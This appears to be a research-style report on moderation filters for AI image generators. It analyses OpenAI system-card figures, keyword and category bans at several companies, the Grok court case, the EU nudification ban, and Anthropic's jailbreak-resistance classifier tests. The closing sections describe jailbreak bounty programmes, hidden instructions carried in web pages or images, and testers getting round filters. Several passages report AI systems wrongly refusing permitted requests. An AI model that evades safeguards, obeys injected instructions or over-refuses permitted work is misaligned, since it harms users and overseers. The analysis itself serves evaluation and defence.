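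A language model can take such context into account, but with the chat model switched on, the system still refused about one in five of the permitted requests on these subjects. Evidently, a model that can read context still refuses requests in uncertain cases.

The 0.1% rate in the row with 25 examples is somewhat suspicious. A simple count could not produce it, since one failure in 25 would be 4%. OpenAI may have run each example many times or let its automatic grader give partial marks. Either way, 25 examples are too few to show how the system handles requests for illicit instructions.

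### A detector that mistakes adults for children

The same addendum contains a rare measurement of a detector that enforces a category ban. At launch, OpenAI refused all edits to realistic photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise such photographs. The classifier sorts each uploaded picture into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. It should label a photograph "child" if both an adult and a child appear in it.

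OpenAI tested it on almost 4,000 pictures, about half of them drawings or other non-photorealistic images.

| Group | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier found 97% of the photographs of children. The table doesn't show how many adults it mistook for children, but the figures are enough to estimate the number.

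With a recall of 0.97, the classifier correctly labelled about 1,080 of the 1,113 photographs of children. Its precision of 0.80 means that four fifths of the pictures it labelled "child" were photographs of children, so it gave about 1,350 pictures that label, about 270 of them wrongly. Those 270 were either adults or non-photorealistic pictures. The same arithmetic on the other two rows shows that few of them can have been non-photorealistic, since the classifier labelled most of the non-photorealistic pictures it got wrong as "adult". Allowing for rounding, it labelled between about 180 and 206 of the 919 adults (20% to 22%) as "child".

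OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and warned that it might flag younger-looking adults. But a ban on editing photographs of children that relied on this classifier could block more photographs of adults than of children. If 100 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs of people showed a child, at these error rates it would block edits to 97 of those and to roughly 180 to 200 photographs of adults. The share of adults wrongly flagged could be lower in actual use if the test included unusually many young adults.

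### How much each layer of ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught

In April 2026, OpenAI published the first of its image cards to separate the prompt layer from the image layer. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 pictures from them. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 pictures (22.0%) violated the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each layer would have stopped.

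OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws. Very few of the first 3,112 results violated the policy, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more, for a total of 6,944 pictures. Its published totals give the following breakdown.

| Violating pictures | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers would have caught | 469 | 173 |
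| Only the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

In standard mode, the prompt layer would have caught 529 of the 685 pictures, a recall of 77.2%, and the image layer would have caught 598, or 87.3%. Both layers would have caught 469 of the pictures, and at least one would have caught 658, or 96.1%.

In OpenAI's figures, the prompt layer caught 60 (69%) of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image layer missed. Without the prompt layer, the number of forbidden pictures shown would have risen from 27 to 87. OpenAI calls those 60 pictures the prompt layer's incremental contribution, which comes to 8.8% of the total and makes the layer look more dispensable than it was.

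The boundary between the layers is not quite clear. OpenAI attributes the image layer's 598 catches to its safety reasoning model, but in live use that model also reads the request's text before the generator starts. If OpenAI counted what the model caught in the text as part of the image layer's total, the 77.2% covers only the earliest check, and the text checks together would have caught more.

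### Whether the layers miss the same cases

Two layers protect a service best when they fail on different requests. If their misses were independent, the share that slipped past both would be the product of their separate miss rates:

expected share missed = (1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.029

That is 2.9% of 685, or about 20 pictures. The actual number was 27, or 3.9%. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those the image layer missed.

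The layers may plausibly share some weaknesses. A request for a realistic picture of a public figure in an invented but undramatic situation uses ordinary words and produces an ordinary-looking picture, so neither the text nor the image contains much for a filter to detect. Still, the evidence is thin, because the excess is only seven pictures and chance would produce an association this strong about one time in twenty if the layers were independent.

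Grading errors could also make the layers' misses appear to overlap. If the grader wrongly marked an acceptable picture as violating, both layers would rightly let it through, but the test would record a shared miss. About ten such errors among the 27 would account for the whole association.

In thinking mode, the overlap nearly disappears. Independent layers would have missed 12.0% of the violating pictures, and the actual layers missed 12.5%, a difference of two pictures. Because OpenAI ran the prompts more than once, some of the 464 pictures probably came from the same prompt, which makes these percentages less certain than if each picture had come from a different prompt.

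### Why recall fell in thinking mode

The prompt layer's recall on the same prompts dropped from 77.2% in standard mode to 47.8% in thinking mode. The combined recall of the two layers dropped from 96.1% to 87.5%.

The most likely reason is that the thinking model had already removed the easy cases. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures where possible, and the share of prompts that produced a violating picture fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. The remaining violations presumably came from requests whose harm the model had failed to recognise. A prompt filter would tend to miss the same requests, so its recall could fall even if the filter itself had not changed.

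The table shows what share of all test pictures would have been both violating and visible to the user with different filters switched on. This share is easier to compare.

| Filters in use | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both layers | 0.87% | 0.84% |

With both layers on, the two modes are almost equally safe, although their recall differs by more than eight percentage points. Thinking mode produces far fewer violating pictures before filtering, but its filters miss a larger share of them. An operator who looked only at recall would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was more dangerous.

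OpenAI reports that 99.1% of results in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were safe. Much of that safety comes from the generator, since 78.0% of the pictures in standard mode and 93.3% in thinking mode would have been acceptable without a filter.

The grader may also miss the same kinds of violations as the safety model. If so, the count left out some violating pictures, and the true recall of both layers is lower than the published figure. Taking ten judgments from the same grader reduces random errors but not errors it makes every time.

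### ChatGPT Images 2.5

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the special-purpose text classifiers that checked prompts before generation with an LLM policy check. Few operators have published a comparison of two kinds of prompt filter in the same product, so it would be very useful to know whether the new design caught more. OpenAI's card for version 2.5 doesn't make that comparison. It reports only what the whole system did with each test prompt, not what each layer did.

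The release includes two generators, called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both, along with version 2.0, on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures.

| System | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new systems blocked less than version 2.0 and produced more acceptable pictures. The differences are statistically significant, but they could come from a more lenient LLM policy check or from a generator that turned more of the bad requests into acceptable pictures.

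The fall in unsafe pictures, from 1.64% to 1.09%, is not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits experiments that give two systems the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the systems had different outcomes, to check whether those prompts favour one system more than chance would explain.

The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but all three percentages in the last column fit a total of 3,112, the same as in April, with 34, 44 and 51 unsafe pictures. If that is right, no more than about ten prompts can have produced an unsafe picture from both Sunburst and version 2.0, because the difference between 34 and 51 was not significant, and with more overlap it would have been. Most of Sunburst's failures would then have been on prompts that version 2.0 handled safely. A rate measured with one attempt per prompt may therefore give little idea of which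 prompts will fail next time.

### Two figures for the same product

The April card implies that version 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 0.87% of the test results, but the September card gives a figure of 1.64%. Comparing the April figure with Sunburst's 1.09% would make the new version look less safe. The September test, which gave both versions the same prompts, suggests that the new version is slightly safer.

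OpenAI counted different things in the two cards. In April, it had finished pictures graded and checked which of the violating ones the filters would have caught. In September, it sorted each prompt into one of three outcomes, so a prompt could count as blocked even if no picture was generated. OpenAI labels the column for blocked prompts as unsafe generation, but its definition requires only that the moderation system blocked the prompt and the user saw nothing.

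Other conditions may have changed too. OpenAI says the September results apply only to the safeguards and the fixed set of prompts it tested, and that its automatic labels may contain errors. If both tests used 3,112 prompts, the number of unsafe pictures from version 2.0 rose from 27 to 51, which is too large a change to be due to chance, so the grading, the prompts or the safeguards must have differed.

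Figures can therefore be compared safely only within a single card. The March 2025 figures are even harder to compare with the others, because their safety score comes from different prompts and a version of the grading that OpenAI has since replaced. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI says it moved from matching requests against a list of policy categories towards judging the harm an output could actually do.

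### Differences between policy areas

The rate for version 2.5 varies widely by subject. The last column of the table below estimates the share of harmful results that the filters missed. It divides the number of unsafe pictures shown by that number plus the number of requests blocked. This assumes that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe picture. If some would not have, the true share is higher.

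| Policy area, Sunburst | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

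The filters missed fewer than one in a hundred unsafe results for sexual content, but more than one in five for wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the finished picture, whereas a model may not distinguish a diagram of how to commit a crime from any other diagram if it doesn't work out what the steps achieve. The sample is small, however. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, of which 25 were blocked and seven produced an unsafe picture.

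For extremism, which the table omits, Sunburst produced no unsafe pictures, while version 2.0 had a rate of 2.56%. The apparent improvement may be a single picture, because the percentages are consistent with a group of only 39 prompts.

The system also blocked sexual content most often, refusing 89.1% of those prompts compared with at most about a quarter in any other area. Perhaps the generator rarely turns a sexual request into an acceptable picture, so the filters have to block most of them. Or the filters may block many sexual requests that would have produced acceptable pictures. Cheng and colleagues found high rates of wrong refusal on this subject in older products, but OpenAI's test contained no harmless prompts that could show whether this product has the same problem.

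The results for version 2.5 describe an older product. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version on November 4, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

### What the cards for 2.0 and 2.5 leave out

Neither card gives a false-positive rate for the prompt layer, so recall is hard to interpret. The 2025 addendum included an acceptance score, which would be low for a filter that refused everything, but OpenAI dropped that score from the two later cards.

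The omission matters more as the service grows. OpenAI said in November 2026 that people were creating 4 billion pictures a week with its products. If the number of requests is similar, each 0.1 percentage point in the false-positive rate means about 4 million wrong refusals a week. In 2025, the filters alone wrongly refused 0.4% of realistic requests, which would be about 16 million a week at the 2026 volume. OpenAI has changed the filters since then, so the current rate could be well above or below 0.4%.

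OpenAI probably had the data for a rough estimate of how often its prompt layer wrongly refuses requests. In the April test, 2,427 of the pictures made in standard mode were acceptable, and the company could have counted how many of the prompts behind them the layer would have refused. Some of those refusals would have been reasonable, since all the prompts were attempts to get a forbidden picture. A proper estimate needs harmless requests from ordinary users.

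The cards don't compare the prompt layer with a word list either, although such a comparison would be easy to make. The most useful result would be the number of pictures a list would have stopped among the 27 that both layers missed. If the learned filters already caught every prompt on which a list would act correctly, the list would only add wrong refusals, even if it caught 60% of all violating prompts. A list that caught far fewer could be worth having if it caught prompts the models missed, such as those naming particular people.

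Where OpenAI mentions precision in these cards, it gives no numbers. For version 2.0, it assembled 772 pictures that might help someone make dangerous biological substances and tested its safety monitor on them. OpenAI reports only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar systems for text.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that gpt-image-2 rejected a request for six pictures even at the "low" moderation setting, although ChatGPT always accepted it. The developer adds that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without giving a reason. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but if some refusals appear only as missing pictures, developers who count error messages will miss them. This developer found the developer interface stricter than ChatGPT, whereas OVERT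 found DALL-E 3 much stricter on the website than through the developer interface.

OpenAI has been more open about a different kind of classifier. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has sections on performance in live use, how to interpret precision in that setting, and differences between demographic groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. The tool checks images instead of prompts, so its results can't replace the missing results for prompt classifiers. But they suggest a company can publish live precision even for a very sensitive filter.

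### Google's generator and outside tests

Operators' model cards also report the quality of their generators' images. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* rates the model at 1,268 for infographics, compared with 1,087 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. Such ratings don't indicate how well the filters work.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro (Google's public name for Gemini 3 Pro Image) and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety test prompts, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

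Google's 52% and OpenAI's 99% are not comparable because the prompts and graders were different. OpenAI judged pictures by its own policy, while an outside benchmark may count as unsafe a picture that the operator deliberately allows.

The two generators also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a risky prompt and draw something milder, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream either blocked the request or let it through, and when its filters failed, the pictures were often highly toxic. A service that relies on blocking has little other protection once a prompt passes the filter. Altering prompts gives some protection after that point but, as with SafeGuider, makes wrong decisions harder to count.

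OpenAI's published rates come from fixed sets of prompts, whereas an adaptive tester changes a request after each refusal. Outside testers still obtained forbidden images in 2026. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that testers got them from both OpenAI's and Google's models. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a BBC investigation that got them from ChatGPT.

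## Cases in which a service added or removed a hard restriction

Midjourney, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all added or dropped a hard restriction since 2023, usually in a hurry and after bad publicity. These cases are the closest substitute for a comparison of a learned filter with a fixed rule in the same product, which OpenAI's system cards don't provide. Accounts of them can show that a filter failed, or refused something harmless, at a particular time, but not how often, because they contain no error rates from before and after the change.

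### Blocked words at Midjourney and Microsoft

In February 2023, Midjourney began refusing prompts that contained words for the reproductive system, such as "placenta", "uterine" and "cervix". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) describes the ban as a temporary measure against pornographic and gory pictures. Some users who tried a banned word temporarily lost access to the service. The ban would also have blocked a midwife who wanted a drawing of a placenta for a leaflet.

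The next month, fake photographs of Donald Trump being arrested, made with Midjourney, spread on social media. The company blocked the word "arrest", which also blocked harmless prompts, such as many scenes for a detective story. Later in 2023, it replaced the word list with an AI moderator meant to judge words in context. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, a quick scan checks each prompt, and users can appeal a refusal to a more powerful and more expensive model. Each user has 25 appeals a day, not counting successful ones. Midjourney hoped the two steps would let almost every innocent prompt through.

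The result depends on the users as well as the models. If the scan wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless prompts, users object to a share *u* of those refusals, and the second model grants a share *g* of the objections, then

false-positive rate = *f*(1 − *ug*)

Suppose the scan wrongly refuses 5% of harmless prompts and the second model reverses 90% of those refusals when users object. The final rate of wrongful refusals is 0.5% if every affected user objects, but 2.75% if only half do. Users can also object when their prompts do violate the rules, and each such prompt that the second model wrongly approves lowers recall.

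Riccio and colleagues' 2024 audit found signs of keyword blocking at Midjourney, so particular words may still have affected whether a request was blocked after the change. The company may have kept some words on its list, or its moderator may have learned to react to them.

In 2024, Midjourney also returned to a hard restriction, this time on a category. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tried to make election disinformation with several image generators and succeeded in 41% of its attempts overall and 65% of those with Midjourney. A few weeks later, the company moved to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When GZERO Media requested a picture of the two men shaking hands, the AI moderator blocked the request. In GZERO Media's view, Midjourney did not want to decide which political speech was acceptable. A ban spares a company that decision, even if a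 learned model enforces the ban, as it did here. It is unclear how long this ban lasted.

In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to US regulators and the company's board that its Copilot image generator made harmful pictures too easily, O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. The pictures included demons and monsters alongside terms from the abortion debate, and teenagers with assault rifles. Microsoft responded within days by blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", slang for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried the phrases and confirmed that Copilot refused them. The block also covered a misspelling, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

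None of these phrases is a request for violence. The fault was in the generator, which added disturbing content to harmless requests, so a filter that interpreted the phrases correctly would have allowed them. But if requests are judged by the pictures they produce, some of these were violations, and a word list could block them while Microsoft worked on the generator. An advantage of word lists is that an operator can add a phrase in minutes without having to explain why it leads to disturbing pictures.

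The block also stops harmless uses. If Microsoft matched the phrases wherever they appeared, it would have refused a poster for a public debate on abortion. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that violent car-crash scenes and possible copyright violations were still a problem after the change. GZERO Media lists examples of such possible violations from before the change, including Disney-branded handguns and vape pens. It is unclear how long Microsoft kept the phrases on its list.

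### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google added a hard restriction in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini app from generating any images of people. It had launched the feature three weeks earlier, and users had complained about inaccurate pictures of historical figures. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

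A better prompt filter would not have solved either problem, because the requests broke no policy. The ban stopped the inaccurate pictures by refusing every request for a picture of a person, including harmless ones. While it lasted, it made the second problem worse, because Gemini had previously refused only some of those harmless requests. Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* reported that Gemini could still draw animals and other subjects.

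Google called the pause temporary. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better launch procedures and more testing. The pause had ended by 2026, when Dai and colleagues tested Google's Nano Banana 2 and it returned pictures for most of their prompts about groups of people.

### OpenAI and public figures

OpenAI's DALL-E generators had included measures meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures under the same rules as edits to photographs of other people, including the rules on erotic, violent and hateful content. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech.

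The opt-out is also a hard restriction, because it blocks requests based on who is depicted, whatever the picture is for. It affects far fewer requests than the old ban and covers only people who have chosen it.

OpenAI also refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which it described as a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. The rule depends on whether the artist is alive, not on whether the picture would harm anyone. It would block a painter's request for a quick draft in her own style. A prompt that described her brushwork and colours without naming her might pass, because the filter would have little to identify her by.

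Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, made the fullest argument for the new approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest and easiest to the people who set the rules. But those people rarely consider what a refusal prevents. A harmful picture may cause a scandal, but nobody reports the joke or lesson that was never made. If the people setting the rules weigh each small benefit separately against a hypothetical disaster, they will usually choose the restriction, even if the benefits together matter a great deal. Jang added that people keep finding uses the company's staff hadn't imagined, so the staff should not decide what others may create.

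Jang said that an earlier model's refusals of requests such as "make this person heavier" implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang also said that a complete ban on swastikas would block educational pictures along with propaganda, so OpenAI was trying to identify the harmful uses instead.

Jang is right that wrong refusals are easy to overlook, and OpenAI's 2026 cards for its image service omit them. But some harms are just as hard to see. A person in a humiliating fake picture may never learn that it exists, and may not be a customer who could complain. An opt-out protects only those who know about it and act in time, which is easier for a politician with a press office than for someone who has only just become famous.

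The argument also depends on a filter that can distinguish the uses. Jang cites progress on more precise technical tools but gives no measurements. In OpenAI's tests of the same product, the full system still refused about a fifth of permitted requests about violence, abuse and hate, even with the finer rules.

### Photographs of children

Jang made an exception for minors, for whom OpenAI chose stronger protections. At launch, users could not edit photorealistic pictures of children, though they could ask for one of an imaginary child. OpenAI said it would evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later.

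The best case for a ban of this kind rests on how much worse one error is than the other. Let *L* be the harm done by an abusive edit that gets through, and *c* the harm done by refusing an innocent one. A ban is better than a filter that judges each edit if

*L* / *c* > extra innocent edits refused / extra abusive edits stopped

Suppose people request 100,000 edits to photographs of children, of which 100 are abusive. The figures in this example are invented, except for a 97% detection rate taken from the recall of OpenAI's classifier. A learned filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate misses 10 abusive edits and refuses 999 innocent ones. A ban whose detector recognises 97% of the photographs misses 3 abusive edits and refuses about 96,900 innocent ones. The ban stops 7 more abusive edits but refuses about 95,900 more innocent ones, or roughly 13,700 for each additional abusive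 edit stopped. Many people would accept that exchange to prevent a sexual picture of a real child, but hardly anyone would accept it to prevent an unflattering picture of a senator.

The case for the ban is stronger if abusers adapt by rewording their requests. A filter that judges the edit may rely heavily on the user's wording, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. If rewording cut the learned filter's recall from 90% to 50%, the ban would stop 47 more abusive edits than the filter, but it would block about 2,000 innocent edits for each of those 47. The ban depends on whether the photograph shows a child, which an abuser who wants a picture of a particular child can't easily change.

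The ban still relies on a learned model, which OpenAI adapted from a classifier it had built for Sora, its video generator, to recognise minors. The company tuned the model to label doubtful cases as children, so the ban also stops some young-looking adults from editing pictures of themselves.

That tuning makes the ban wrongly refuse many more edits. If users in the example also uploaded 900,000 photographs of adults, the ban would refuse roughly 180,000 to 200,000 of those edits, since the classifier mistook about a fifth of the adults in OpenAI's test for children. The number of wrong refusals for each extra abusive edit stopped would rise from about 13,700 to about 40,000, even after allowing for a 1% error rate on adults in the learned filter.

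OpenAI has other safeguards that may prevent an abusive picture when the classifier that detects children misses a photograph of one. It compares uploads with known child abuse images and uses a classifier to look for new ones in both uploads and finished pictures. These checks reduce the harm from missed photographs, and they would also reduce the harm from requests missed by a filter that judged each edit.

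### Grok and edits of real people

xAI imposed its restrictions after abuse had become widespread. PPC Land (2026) dates the launch of image editing in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to December 29, 2025. People soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This restricted who could make requests but not what they could request, so a non-paying user could not generate even a landscape, while a subscriber could still ask Grok to undress a stranger. The payment requirement may have deterred some abusers, since payments make users easier to trace.

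Five days later, the social network X, which offers Grok to its users, announced a category ban under which Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the ban applied to subscribers too. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explains that a second rule covered new pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, but only in some jurisdictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes X as limiting its restriction to places "where it's illegal".

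These rules would block some harmless requests, such as a shop's request to change the colour of a swimsuit on its own model. The geographical limit also leaves a gap if it depends on the user's location, because the person pictured may live elsewhere.

The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block on edits wasn't yet working. In March, Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court. Shortly before the hearing, it used Grok to make a video of an undressed person. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reports that the court cited this video as one reason to doubt that the January measures worked. The video shows that people could still get round the restrictions two months after X announced them, though not how often.

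### A court order that requires results

On March 26, 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the companies to stop generating and distributing sexual images that fully or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also prohibited child sexual abuse material. According to a European Audiovisual Observatory summary, X may not offer Grok while people can still use it to make illegal content. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, which PPC Land says applies separately to each of three companies. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the order the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexualised content.

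xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for the actions of malicious users, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). The first half of that argument is surely true of any filter. Suppose users make 1,000 forbidden requests a day and the filters catch each with 99.9% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through on a given day is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

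If one forbidden picture is enough to breach the order, a company using a filter with excellent recall would still breach it on most days. The daily penalty is the same for one picture as for a thousand. If every breach were detected, a better filter would therefore save the company money only on days when it let no forbidden pictures through. Under those conditions, withdrawing the function is much safer for the company than improving the filter.

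The court's order covers only people living in the Netherlands, but that limit doesn't help xAI much, because a filter can't tell from a photograph where somebody lives. Offlimits (2026) concludes that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, since it does not check where victims live. That is the winning side's interpretation, but it is hard to see how else xAI could be sure of complying without checking the identity of everyone in an uploaded photograph.

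In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom continued its own investigation after X announced the January restrictions. According to Crowell & Moring, Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October. Britain has also created offences for making or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

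### The European Union's ban

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without consent. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final version, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on December 2.

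The law prohibits companies from selling any system intended to make non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator is illegal only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct misuse. Both conditions apply to child sexual abuse material too, although other criminal laws may be stricter.

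The regulation's introductory notes list prompt guardrails, content classifiers, filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to evade them in foreseeable ways. An operator can therefore choose between hard restrictions and learned filters. A word list would probably not be enough by itself, because users can be expected to reword their prompts, and rewording was very effective against a list in the CoPro test. A learned filter might be enough if the operator has evidence that it works.

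The European Union also defines the forbidden pictures more narrowly than X or the Amsterdam court. The law covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. It does not cover partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts hidden, so most edits that put someone in a bikini fall outside it. It also does not cover changing the brightness or background of an existing intimate picture. X's broader ban on bikini edits gives the company some margin for error, because a filter designed to stop them should also stop most attempts at full nudity. The Amsterdam order covers partial undressing, so a company whose filter is designed only to satisfy the EU law could still breach the order.

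Consent is the hardest part of the definition for a filter to handle. A detector can look for nudity and perhaps recognise that a picture shows a real person, but neither the prompt nor the picture proves that the person agreed. A service that doesn't collect evidence of consent has little choice but to refuse all realistic nude pictures of identifiable people. The law therefore gives general services a reason to ban the whole category, though it doesn't require them to, and such a ban stops consenting adults from using the service to make pictures that the law permits.

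The fines also encourage services to filter more, since the new provisions contain no penalty for refusing lawful requests. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies, which is the percentage if turnover exceeds €500 million. How much filtering a general service needs is still unsettled, and the European Commission is inviting comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

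## Experiments on jailbreak and prompt-injection filters for language models

Under the EU's new law, an image service's safeguards should keep working when users try to evade them in foreseeable ways. Most published tests of image filters use fixed sets of prompts, so they show little about how well the filters work against users who keep trying. Chatbot companies have tested this more thoroughly, in some cases by paying people to defeat their filters.

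Much of this research applies to image services, whose filters also read written requests and have to tell bad ones from harmless ones that use the same words. Image generators also increasingly work behind chat models. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, and users can upload pictures for it to edit, so a web page or an uploaded picture could carry hidden instructions into the system.

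The results apply less well to output checks on image generators. An image service can check the finished picture, but a chatbot usually displays its answer while still writing it, so its output filter has to classify unfinished text. A chatbot can also give forbidden information in a disguised form for the user to decode, but a forged photograph of a politician has to look like the politician to be useful, so an output filter can check for the likeness.

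### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains filters on machine-written examples. Staff first write a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it forbids content about obtaining restricted chemicals but permits high-school chemistry. A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors and trains two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's answer.

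With this method, the operator of a filter like DiffGuard could forbid company logos without having to collect and label prompts by hand.

Sharma and colleagues found that including examples from the permitted list in the training data improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though the data already contained other harmless text. This is probably because the examples show where the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests lies, as the safe rewrites did for Latent Guard. A classifier that places this boundary more accurately can use a stricter threshold without refusing more harmless requests.

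### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told the testers how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission once after learning which answers had counted. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

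However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted content. In a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, these classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be chance. The computing power required rose by 23.7%. The paper's best-known results therefore describe two different systems, the overly strict prototype that people attacked and the usable classifiers that were tested on a fixed set of prompts.

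The increase in refusals, though small on average, was also larger for chemists. The newer classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Claude alone refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. With only Claude's own training as a safeguard, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, so it stopped about six in seven of the prompts that Claude alone would have answered. Adding the output classifier as well cut the rate to 0.5%. The input classifier's effect is good evidence that checking requests can help against people trying to evade the filter, but these classifiers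 belonged to the prototype with the 44% refusal rate.

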